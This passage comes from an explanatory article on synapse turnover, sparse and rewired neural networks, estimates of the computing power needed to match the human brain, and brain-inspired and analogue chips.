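The researchers built a computer model of the circuit to test whether losing spines can be useful. After simulated fear learning, dendrites responded more to the dangerous tone than to a harmless one. Restoring the connections the model had lost reduced this difference, but adding the same strength to random connections didn't. The pattern is reversed in the auditory cortex, where fear learning adds spines and later safety training removes them, so neither growth nor loss alone shows that a memory has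 formed.

### Memories that outlast their synapses

If synapses keep disappearing, something else has to preserve what they store. A stable core of large spines could hold some memories. Memories could also last because several synapses join the same two neurons. As long as enough of these synapses remain, the neurons keep firing together, which helps replacements survive. *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* describes a model of this kind, in which connections form faster than they fade. The model reproduces the spine changes in mice that learned the reaching task.

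A memory could also survive in a larger group of neurons. If the group stays densely connected, activity in some of its neurons can still spread to the rest, even when individual connections change.

Kaster, Czappa and colleagues (2024) showed in *Building a realistic, scalable memory model with independent engrams* that rewiring can store associations even if no synapse changes strength. Each neuron in their simulation grows connection points when it has been too quiet and removes them when it has been too active. When two groups of neurons are stimulated together, both first lose connections. When the stimulation ends, their activity falls below the target, so both regrow connection points at the same time, and many of these join up. Later, stimulating one group activates the other.

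The largest simulation held 343 such memories in 4 million neurons, about one per 12,000 neurons. It demonstrates the mechanism but is little guide to how much a brain can store. Fauth and colleagues also describe simpler models in which rewiring greatly increases the number of patterns a network can store, especially if the network has few connections. These models are hard to test because a complete wiring map shows the circuit at only one moment, and repeated imaging follows only a small part of it.

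### How much a choice of partners can store

Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda (2004), in *Cortical rewiring and information storage*, argued that rewiring could substantially increase the brain's storage capacity because each neuron in the cortex has synapses with only some of the axons within its reach. The pattern of connections can therefore store information, in addition to the strength of each synapse.

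Suppose a neuron can connect to any K of N possible partners. The number of different choices is

C = N! / (K!(N − K)!).

A neuron that picks 2 of 5 partners has 10 choices, which can encode log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. For large numbers, a good approximation is

log₂ C ≈ N × [−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)],

where f = K/N is the fraction of possible partners that the neuron uses. If it uses 10,000 out of 100,000, f is 0.1, and

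log₂ C ≈ 100,000 × (0.332 + 0.137) ≈ 47,000 bits.

That is 4.7 bits per synapse, about as much information as Samavat and colleagues estimate a synapse's strength can store. The choice of partners could therefore roughly double the information the neuron stores.

A computer can record the same wiring in several ways:

| Method | Total bits | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 47,000 | 4.7 |
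| Sorted list that stores only the gaps between addresses | 48,000 | 4.8 |
| One yes-or-no bit for each possible partner | 100,000 | 10 |
| List of full addresses | 170,000 | 17 |
| Full table of 4-bit weights, 90% of them zero | 400,000 | 40 |

The full table includes the strengths of the connections, which would add 40,000 bits to each of the other rows.

A full address takes 17 bits because 2¹⁷ is the first power of two above 100,000. A list of addresses wastes bits by recording the order of a neuron's partners, which doesn't affect the neuron. Sorting the list removes this waste. The average gap between addresses is then only 10, so a simple code can store each gap in about 4.8 bits.

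Software can therefore store wiring almost as compactly as the theory allows, but it has to decode the gaps before it can use them. A synapse needs no stored address because its axon already leads to the right place, though the brain has to grow and maintain that axon.

### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 100,000 possible partners is slightly high. Stepanyants, Hof and Chklovskii (2002) used anatomical measurements to estimate how many axons pass close enough to a dendrite for a spine to reach them. Neurons used about 26% of these opportunities in the mouse neocortex and 12 to 23% in the visual cortex of macaques. The formula gives 3.2 bits per synapse at 26% and 4.4 bits at 12%.

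The calculation also assumes that learning determines every connection. If a fifth of the synapses are in random places and nothing marks which ones, the wiring conveys only about 2.6 bits per synapse. Many possible partners carry similar signals, so swapping one for another may make little difference to the neuron. The brain also may not be able to retrieve all the information counted in the capacity, because a neuron's full list of partners can't be worked out from its output.

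Writing this information is also slow. If an experience leaves a neuron with four lasting new connections, chosen from 90,000 unused partners, that choice encodes only about 61 bits. Most of the 47,000 bits must therefore come from early development or build up over a great many experiences. Chklovskii and colleagues acknowledge that rewiring requires more elaborate machinery and makes learning slower.

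Rewiring helps when connections are scarce, as they are in a brain. It adds no new function to a network that already has every possible connection, because a missing connection has the same effect as one with a weight of zero.

### Pruning and regrowing connections in software

The simplest way to remove connections from an artificial network is to prune it after training. The program ranks the weights by size, sets the smallest to zero and usually trains the rest a little longer. If a unit has weights of 0.40, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.35, removing the middle two barely changes its output. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh showed in *SparseGPT* (2023) that this can work on very large models if the program also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. They removed up to 60% of the weights from language models that had about 175 billion, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining.

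Pruning a finished network saves nothing during training. Dynamic sparse training, which is closer to what the brain does, keeps the number of connections small from the beginning. Decebal Mocanu and colleagues introduced a method called SET in 2018:

1. Start with a small, random set of connections.
2. Train their weights for a while.
3. Remove the connections with weights closest to zero, for example the weakest 30%.
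4. Add the same number of new connections in random places.
5. Repeat.

RigL, which Utku Evci and colleagues published in 2020, changes the fourth step. It calculates how much the error would fall if each missing connection had a small weight, then adds the connections that would reduce it most. Evci and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with 80% of its connections missing.

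| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| All connections | 76.8% |
| A fifth of the connections, random and fixed | 70.6% |
| A fifth, with random regrowth (SET) | 72.9% |
| A fifth, with guided regrowth (RigL) | 74.6% |
| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6% |

This is good evidence that rewiring itself is useful. All the sparse networks had the same number of connections, but random regrowth recovered over a third of the lost accuracy and guided regrowth nearly two-thirds. Filopodia resemble SET more than RigL, because a neuron has no known way to calculate the value of a synapse before forming it.

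Results for language models are more limited. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs to perform as fully connected* (Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that favours new connections between units that already share many neighbours. With 30% of the usual connections, models trained with this rule beat fully connected ones on some language tests, but they were far smaller than commercial models. In 2024 researchers at Neural Magic and Cerebras removed 70% of the weights from a 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. After further training, the reduced model matched the original on several specialised tasks.

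### Why scattered zeros save so little

A graphics chip multiplies small blocks of numbers at once, so it can skip work only if an entire block is zero. If a program sets 90% of the weights to zero at random, the chance that a block of 16 by 16 weights contains only zeros is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about 2 in a trillion. The chip therefore has to process every block, even though nine-tenths of the multiplications are by zero.

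A program could instead list the remaining weights and fetch only the inputs they need. But memory typically delivers two-byte numbers in groups of at least 16. If a unit needs a random tenth of its inputs, about 81% of these groups contain at least one of them, so the program still has to fetch about four-fifths of the data to do a tenth of the arithmetic.

The addresses take up space too. A 4-bit weight with a 17-bit address takes 21 bits, so the list is smaller than a full table only if fewer than 19% of the weights remain. If half remain, it works better to use one bit per position to mark whether a weight is present, which cuts storage from 4 bits per position to an average of 3.

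Since 2020, Nvidia's data-centre chips have been able to skip half of the weights if exactly two in every group of four are zero. This can double the peak speed, but it restricts the choice of connections. Each group has only 6 possible patterns, so that choice can store at most 1.3 bits per remaining weight.

Changing the connections during training also takes extra computation, because the program has to reorganise its lists. Fauth and colleagues describe the same problem in brain simulators, one of which only switches existing synapses on and off. Similarly, many experiments with dynamic sparse training store the full table of weights and multiply the unwanted ones by zero. These experiments can show that a sparse network learns well, but they save little time or energy. However, Fauth and colleagues cite 2026 work in which suitable software trained sparse networks much faster than dense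 ones, with similar accuracy.

### Networks that stop learning

Replacing parts of a network can also keep it able to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of simple tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. For each new pair, the network kept the weights it had learned, except those that led to its final output.

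A neural network can become worse at learning new tasks as it trains on more of them. With one well-tuned setting, a network's accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, no better than that of a network without hidden layers. This differs from forgetting, since the researchers tested the network only on the task it had just practised.

During the decline, some units began to produce zero for every input, so training could no longer adjust them. Others began to do nearly the same thing as their neighbours. The weights also grew larger, which tends to slow learning.

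The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training. The program keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness,

usefulness = |h| × Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Every so often, the program resets one of the lowest-scoring units. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't immediately disturb the rest of the network. New units are then exempt from replacement for a while, because they would otherwise score too low to survive.

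Replacing very few units is enough to keep a network learning. In one experiment, the program reset about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 training steps, and the networks kept learning well over thousands of tasks. The method also helped a simulated four-legged robot keep walking as the friction of the ground changed.

### Does the replacement have to resemble the brain's?

Continual backpropagation resets whole units, whereas the adult cortex mostly replaces single synapses. In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) reset individual weights instead, which is closer to what the brain does. In small networks, and in networks with layer normalisation (a technique similar to batch normalisation), this worked better than resetting units. In larger networks without layer normalisation, the two methods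 worked equally well.

Other remedies involve no replacement. Dohare and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights helped in some of their tests. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle and colleagues got good results by combining such a penalty with layer normalisation. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ma and colleagues removed random connections before training and then left the wiring unchanged. Their networks still resisted the loss of plasticity better than dense ones.

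Turnover is therefore one of several ways to keep a network adaptable. An algorithm for it needs a measure of usefulness, a rule for removal and a source of new candidates. A program can supply all three with ordinary arithmetic and random numbers, so the benefit doesn't depend on living tissue. No one has shown that spine turnover protects brains from the failure that Dohare and colleagues found.

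The savings from removing a connection depend much more on the hardware. When a spine disappears, the cell no longer has to maintain it and another synapse can use the space, whereas a chip still stores and multiplies as many numbers as before when a program resets a weight.

Resetting helps a network learn the next task but does little to preserve what it learned from earlier ones, which continual learning also requires. A unit that seems useless now may hold something the network will need later. Hu and colleagues suggest that brains reduce this risk by grouping related new spines on the same dendritic branch, where changes are less likely to interfere with other memories.

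## How much biological detail software must reproduce

Software can imitate rewiring and the other mechanisms described so far, but each one takes extra computation, so the computing power a machine needs to do what a brain does depends on how many of these mechanisms it can leave out. Two estimates of that computing power differ by a factor of about 400 million, mainly because one is based on what the brain's tasks require and the other on a detailed copy of its biology.

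### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it behaves like a brain because the same things happen inside it, at some chosen level of detail, and a simulation if it only produces similar outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

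Software doesn't need to reproduce the brain's chemistry or changing structure to do the same tasks. A calculator adds correctly without resembling a person in any other way. A neuron that helps locusts jump away from approaching objects seems to multiply, add and take logarithms in its dendrites and cell body. A program can do the same arithmetic without modelling the cell.

Even a good emulation would soon stop matching a brain spike for spike. Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman found that adding a single spike to a large simulated network changed its whole firing pattern within half a second. Real brains cope with noise that constantly shifts their spikes, so most of what they do probably doesn't depend on the exact timing of each spike.

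### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a person can, assuming someone has already written or trained the right software. This amount may be far more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to predict when advanced AI might arrive.

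Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. For signals at synapses, the formula is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike received.

The low estimate uses 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.1 spikes a second and 1 FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s. One FLOP might be enough because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high estimate uses 10¹⁵ synapses, 1 spike a second and 100 FLOPs per spike, which gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The extra FLOPs allow for details such as the random release of neurotransmitter and the way a synapse's current rises and fades.

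The functional method starts from software that already does part of the brain's job. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith uses an image-recognition network that needs 10⁹ FLOPs per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Suppose that matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. The whole brain would then need

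10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s,

or 10¹⁶ with the smaller share. Carlsmith calls some of these assumptions "very made-up". Estimates based on the retina range even more widely, from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on how much of the retina's work the software has to reproduce.

The limit method divides the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer limit. An ideal computer with that much power could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Matching the brain could take more, since the brain may not work through operations that resemble FLOPs.

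The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimates that the brain's neurons pass 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals to each other per second. Supercomputers that pass signals at this rate in a standard test can usually perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this result but did not check it.

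Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. The methods broadly agree, but several of the ranges are so wide that they would almost certainly overlap anyway. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates.

### What dendrites, learning and chemicals would add

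A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. In Carlsmith's figures for 100 billion neurons, the amount of computation this takes varies enormously with the neuron model.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Point neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simple spiking neuron | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track ion channels but ignore the cell's shape | 10¹⁷ |
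| Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network | 10²¹ |
| The detailed simulation which that network copied | Perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith considers the third row more than enough. One reason is that dendrites branch like a tree, which limits how many separate calculations they can do. Adding up 1,000 inputs and applying one nonlinear function takes about 1,010 FLOPs, if the function takes 10. Splitting the inputs among 10 branches, each with its own function, raises the total only to 1,120. This assumes the program does the whole sum at every step. If a program without dendrites does almost nothing between spikes, but one with dendrites has to update every branch each millisecond, including dendrites could multiply the computation by 100 or more.

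Learning might add less computation. Backpropagation takes roughly two to three times the computation of running a network alone. Carlsmith roughly estimates that Benna and Fusi's chain of beakers takes 2 to 30 times the computation of a single stored strength. New spines form too rarely to add much. But neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, and one of them, Konrad Kording, suggested to Carlsmith that it might adjust individual ion channels, which far outnumber synapses.

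Chemicals that drift between cells clearly affect behaviour, but they act slowly and often on many neurons at once. Suppose a program tracked 50 of them at each of 100 billion neurons, updating each level 10 times a second at 2 FLOPs per update. That would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate, so a mechanism can be essential to the brain and still add little to the computation required.

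### What today's hardware can do

When Carlsmith wrote, a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An H100 can do 2 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers, the precision Carlsmith guessed would be enough, so one chip now exceeds the central estimate. A cluster of 100,000 B300s could do 1.5 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second at peak, which exceeds the level Carlsmith thought was probably more than enough.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at 4 bits each takes 50 terabytes. A B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so about 174 of them would be needed, drawing 240 kilowatts. They could do enough arithmetic to run more than a thousand identical copies of the brain, so the power per copy could fall below 240 watts if the copies shared each fetched weight. Copies that learned different things could no longer share weights. Zanichelli and colleagues find the same imbalance between memory and arithmetic for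 a mouse brain, which needs only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s but 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, or four to seven B300s.

Language models give a rough check on the low end of Carlsmith's range. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token does about 200 billion FLOPs per token, or 10¹³ FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second. Such models can already do a good deal of skilled work, but 10¹³ FLOP/s may not be enough for everything people do.

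### An estimate based on detailed simulation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that current semiconductors would need far too much energy to produce an AI well beyond human intelligence. They start from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulated parts of a mouse brain in great detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took more than 8 hours at 270 kilowatts, or about 7.8 billion joules.

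A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so one second of its activity would take 7.8 × 10¹³ joules. Stiefel and Coggan assume that a real brain uses 12 joules in that time. They conclude that the brain is 2.7 × 10¹³ times more efficient than a computer. (Their own inputs give 6.5 × 10¹², about a quarter as much.) They then estimate the power of a superintelligence as

P = P_brain × f × G × s,

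where f is that efficiency gap, G is the number of people it has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. With 8 billion people and a threefold advantage, the answer is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or 2% of the Sun's output. Surpassing just one person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

By contrast, an H100 can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 700 watts. For a single human-level brain, with s set to 1, Stiefel and Coggan's figure is 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 460 billion times as much. Their inputs show where the difference comes from:

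| | Stiefel and Coggan | Carlsmith's central estimate on an H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per second of thought | 4.2 × 10²³ | 10¹⁵ | 420 million |
| Energy per FLOP | 185 picojoules | 0.7 picojoules | 260 |
| Inconsistency in the efficiency gap | | | 4 |

The H100's figure is too favorable to the chip, because it leaves out memory and assumes less precise numbers than a detailed simulation would use. But most of the disagreement is about how much computation thinking requires, and researchers can't resolve that by building better chips.

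### Does the same task need the same computation?

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine doesn't have to reproduce the brain's structure. Their crucial premise is that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" anyway. They compare this computation to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it.

The number of steps in a calculation depends on the method, unlike the work needed to pull a cart up a hill, which is set by physics. A program can sort a million numbers by comparing every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons, or produce the same list by merging sorted lists, which takes about 20 million.

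Counting the operations in a detailed simulation also exaggerates how much computation the simulated object performs. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second. If a program needed 100 FLOPs to simulate each transistor for one cycle, simulating the chip in real time would take about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP/s. The chip itself performs only about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so Stiefel and Coggan's method would overstate its efficiency by a factor of about 14 million.

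Existing AI is also hard to reconcile with the premise. If software needed 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts to think like a human, the 150 watt-hours that a coding agent typically uses on a task would run it for less than two billionths of a second. Stiefel and Coggan argue that success in limited domains doesn't count, because human intelligence includes agency and the ability to adapt. That is a fair reason not to treat a coding agent as a whole mind. But they would still need to show that the remaining abilities take hundreds of millions of times more computation, and a simulation of mouse cortex doesn't show this.

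They accept that leaving out precise biological detail might improve efficiency a thousandfold. But they think highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", because proteins, genes and chemical pathways inside the cell also process information. Experiments can test this part of the argument.

### What a fly's wiring predicts

The most impressive success for simple model neurons comes from the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network using the measured wiring of 64 cell types that help the fly see motion. Its neurons had no branches and didn't spike. Each had a voltage that drifted towards the sum of its inputs, and cells of the same type shared the same properties.

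A wiring map doesn't show how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong its synapses are. The researchers found values for these by training the network to detect motion in video, without using recordings of the fly's neurons. Even so, the trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to light or dark and which respond most to motion in a particular direction.

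So for this task, the circuit's wiring and purpose were enough to predict much of what its neurons do. The visual system is an unusually favourable case, since its layout repeats across the eye and researchers already knew what it was for. The trained values may also include the effects of details that the model left out. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the approach works better when neurons have few connections.

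Philip Shiu and colleagues went further in 2024 with a model of the fly's whole central brain, which has more than 125,000 neurons. Every model neuron followed the same simple rule of adding up its inputs, leaking some of the total and firing at a threshold. The model took its connections from the wiring map and used predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted other neurons that respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. It also predicted parts of the circuit for grooming the antennae. Both circuits are short chains from a sensation to a movement, and the model did not include hunger, learning or chemicals that diffuse between neurons.

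### Where simple models fall short

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet no simulation behaves like the real animal across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report models that reproduce particular behaviours when connected to a simulated body. But Randi and colleagues' experiments showed that the worm's wiring diagram is a poor guide to how signals spread, partly because some signals travel outside the wiring. The main obstacle is that researchers haven't measured enough of what the cells do. It can't be computing power, because there are so few cells.

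A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produces rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Models with a single compartment per neuron reproduce these rhythms well, and many different combinations of synapse strengths and ion channels produce nearly the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also lets it move smoothly between modes of operation, and most models can't do this. Researchers who tested models only on the steady rhythm would therefore dismiss as unnecessary some details that the circuit needs to change modes.

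A more accurate model doesn't always require much more computation. Many real neurons fire more slowly as an input continues. The simplest spiking neuron models can't reproduce this, and they take 5 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. Izhikevich's model can, and it takes about 13. According to Izhikevich, it can also reproduce the main firing patterns of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which take 1,200.

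It can also be hard to tell which details a model has missed. Carlsmith describes a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, which is much simpler than a brain and whose design was fully known. The methods revealed patterns in the microprocessor's activity but not how it processes information.

### Emulating larger brains

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) simulated 86 billion simple spiking neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. Moving data limited the speed more than arithmetic did.

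The model is more a demonstration of scale than an emulation of anyone's brain. Lu and colleagues estimated its connections from brain scans divided into 3-millimetre cubes, but a single cube of cortex contains more than 800,000 of the model's neurons. After they fitted the model to a person's scans, its activity during a visual task had a correlation of over 0.65 with the real brain's. This is weak evidence that the model reproduces vision, because the fitting itself makes the two more similar.

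Detailed simulations have become much faster as well. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons that had realistic branches. Simulating one second of activity took about half a minute on the supercomputer Fugaku, compared with more than 8 hours for a similar number of neurons in Stiefel and Coggan's example. Fugaku is far larger than the machine in that example, so energy use fell by much less than running time.

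Measuring brains is now harder than simulating them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Wiring maps are improving faster than recordings. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that checking a map of the mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. AI may reduce this cost dramatically, since one system announced in 2025 made checking 84 times faster on high-quality images. Scientists quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expect a human emulation to be a few decades away.

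These obstacles apply to copying a brain, but an AI developer can skip the measurements and train a network on the task, as Lappalainen and colleagues partly did.

### Does the material matter?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thinking depends on what a thinker is made of. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, such as responding to inputs, affecting other states and guiding behaviour. Anything with the right organisation could then have the same abilities, a view known as substrate independence. Hilary Putnam, who helped to develop functionalism, wrote in 1975 that it wouldn't matter if people were made of Swiss cheese.

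Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues against this view in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). Thagard reasons that information processing depends on the material that does it, because all real information processing needs energy and the amount varies with the material. An abstract description of a mind leaves out these energy needs, but they constrained how brains evolved, because an animal whose brain needed more food than it could find would have died.

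Functionalists can accept both of Thagard's premises, because a process can need a suitable material without needing one particular material. An old computer that uses 50 times as much energy as an efficient laptop can still play chess, and a chess program will choose the same move on either machine if both run it to the end.

Thagard's argument is stronger when time or energy is part of the task, as in catching a ball. Functionalists can include those limits in their description of the function, but then they can no longer claim that any material will do, because some would be too slow. They can claim only that any material works if it can carry out the process quickly enough on the energy available.

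Whether silicon is adequate is an engineering question that depends on how much computation is required. If Stiefel and Coggan were right about that amount, silicon would fail in practice, though it could work in principle. They hold roughly this view, since they reject the claim that only living things can have agency and suggest that a machine made of large organic molecules might succeed. If Carlsmith's central estimate is closer, silicon can perform the computation, and Thagard's argument gives no reason to expect a machine to lack any particular human ability.

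## Chips modelled on the brain and computers made of living neurons

Engineers have built several features of the brain into silicon, so they can measure how much energy each one saves. Skipping work when nothing changes and keeping memory beside the processor can both save a lot of energy, but only on some tasks. Other researchers compute with living neurons, so far only on very simple problems.

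### Chips that wait for spikes

Spiking chips save energy in the way the brain does when most of its neurons stay quiet. SpiNNaker, designed at the University of Manchester, has 18 small general-purpose processor cores per chip, 16 of which simulate up to 255 neurons each. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 specialised cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. Both chips handle a spike in roughly the same way:

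1. A core updates its neurons and finds one whose voltage has crossed the threshold.
2. The core sends out a short message containing that neuron's address. The message needs no time stamp because its arrival marks the time of the spike.
3. The chip's network delivers the message to every core that simulates one of the neuron's targets.
4. Those cores look up the weights for that address and add them to the targets' inputs.

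A silent neuron sends no message, so the chip does no computation for its connections. In the earlier example of a layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 million weights, the chip would do only 3 million additions if 3% of the inputs were active. Loihi 2 can also send ordinary numbers instead of spikes, and it skips the zeros.

Chips modelled on the brain work best when little changes from one moment to the next. Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* describes a video task on which the Loihi 2 chip used 1/150 of a GPU's energy. Researchers had changed the network on Loihi 2 so that it did little work when parts of the picture stayed the same, while the GPU ran the ordinary version. The saving therefore comes from both the chip and the software.

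*All On-Board* (2026) tested learning on Loihi 2. The chip learned to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart, and it also ran the simulation. Training with standard software on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre GPU, used about 1,000 times as much energy and took about 10 times as long. The software and number formats differed, so the comparison wasn't like for like, and such a small task leaves most of a large GPU idle.

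### Chips that keep memory beside the processor

IBM's NorthPole does ordinary arithmetic without spikes, but it borrows another feature of the brain by giving each of its 256 cores its own memory. To run a language model, engineers divide the model among many chips, each of which stores part of one layer. The first chip multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and passes the results to the next chip. The weights and the stored data about earlier words never move.

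DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran a model with 8 billion weights on 84 single-chip NorthPole cards. The system served 28 users at once and gave each a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. The adapted model averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the original, though adapting it to low-precision numbers took up to two weeks of extra training on eight H100s. The cards and their servers drew 10 kilowatts, or about 1 joule per token.

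The researchers didn't test a GPU alongside NorthPole, so only a rough comparison is possible. An H100 GPU can read up to 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025, *More than MACs*). At that rate, reading 8 billion one-byte weights would take 2.4 milliseconds and use 1.7 joules, or 0.06 joules per token if 28 users shared each reading. The real figure would be several times higher, because this estimate leaves out the rest of the server and the data stored for each user. Even so, NorthPole probably has no energy advantage here. It uses an older manufacturing process than the H100, and with 28 users and about 80 cards in sequence, most cards are idle at any moment.

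An earlier test on a model with 3 billion weights was more favourable. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Modha, 2024) reports that NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as a recent GPU set to respond as quickly as possible. GPUs respond fastest with small batches, but they also waste the most energy that way. When the comparison was with a GPU running efficiently, the GPU's delay per token was 46.9 times as long as NorthPole's. The two advantages apply to different GPU settings, so they can't be combined.

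### Multiplying with electric currents

Analogue in-memory computing goes further by using the memory itself to multiply. Each weight is the conductance G of a tiny device, which determines how easily current flows through it. The chip applies each input as a voltage V, so by Ohm's law the current through each device is GV. A shared wire collects the currents, and their total is

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

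With conductances of 3 and 1 microsiemens and inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the currents add up to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 microamps, which a converter turns into a digital number. A grid of such devices can compute a whole layer at once without fetching any weights, much as synapses do.

The main problem is accuracy. Luquin, Mackin and Ambrogio (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, modelled three sources of error: random noise in the devices, rounding in the converters and loss of voltage along the wires. Adding random noise during training made language networks more resistant to the first two. It helped less with the voltage loss, which isn't random and so doesn't average out.

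Researchers have tested this approach mainly on small models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that the language models in earlier studies had 1 to 3 billion weights.

Another option is to choose a model that tolerates errors. Most language models write one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens, so an early mistake affects everything after it. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it can settle uncertain words later. In tests that used 16 analogue chips, *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as models that write one token at a time.

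### A language model on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared Loihi 2 with GPUs on language models. They adapted a 370-million-weight model whose design suits the chip. Within each layer, a weight can only be zero or a fixed positive or negative value, so additions replace most multiplications. The model keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention, so it doesn't reread earlier words.

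The table shows results for 500 tokens of text. The Jetson is a small Nvidia GPU for devices such as robots.

| Chip and model | Tokens written per second | Millijoules per token written | Millijoules per token read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 |
| H100, same model | 13.4 | 10,100 | 6.1 |
| H100, transformer of the same size | 22.4 | 5,500 | 11.3 |
| Jetson, transformer with 400 million weights | 14.3 | 723 | 11.7 |
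| Jetson, transformer with 500 million weights | 13.4 | 791 | 17.9 |

On the H100, the adapted model used more energy than the transformer to generate text, so its design alone doesn't explain Loihi 2's low energy use. But the Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary version, and all the tests served one user at a time. An H100 would match Loihi 2's efficiency if it could serve 25 users at once with little more energy than it uses for one. Batching can save about that much energy. In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025), it cut a Jetson's energy per sample to as little as a twentieth on a small sound-recognition task, though each result took longer.

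The H100 also did better with long prompts, because it can process many of their tokens together. On a 16,000-token prompt, it used 0.9 millijoules to read each token, a quarter of what Loihi 2 used.

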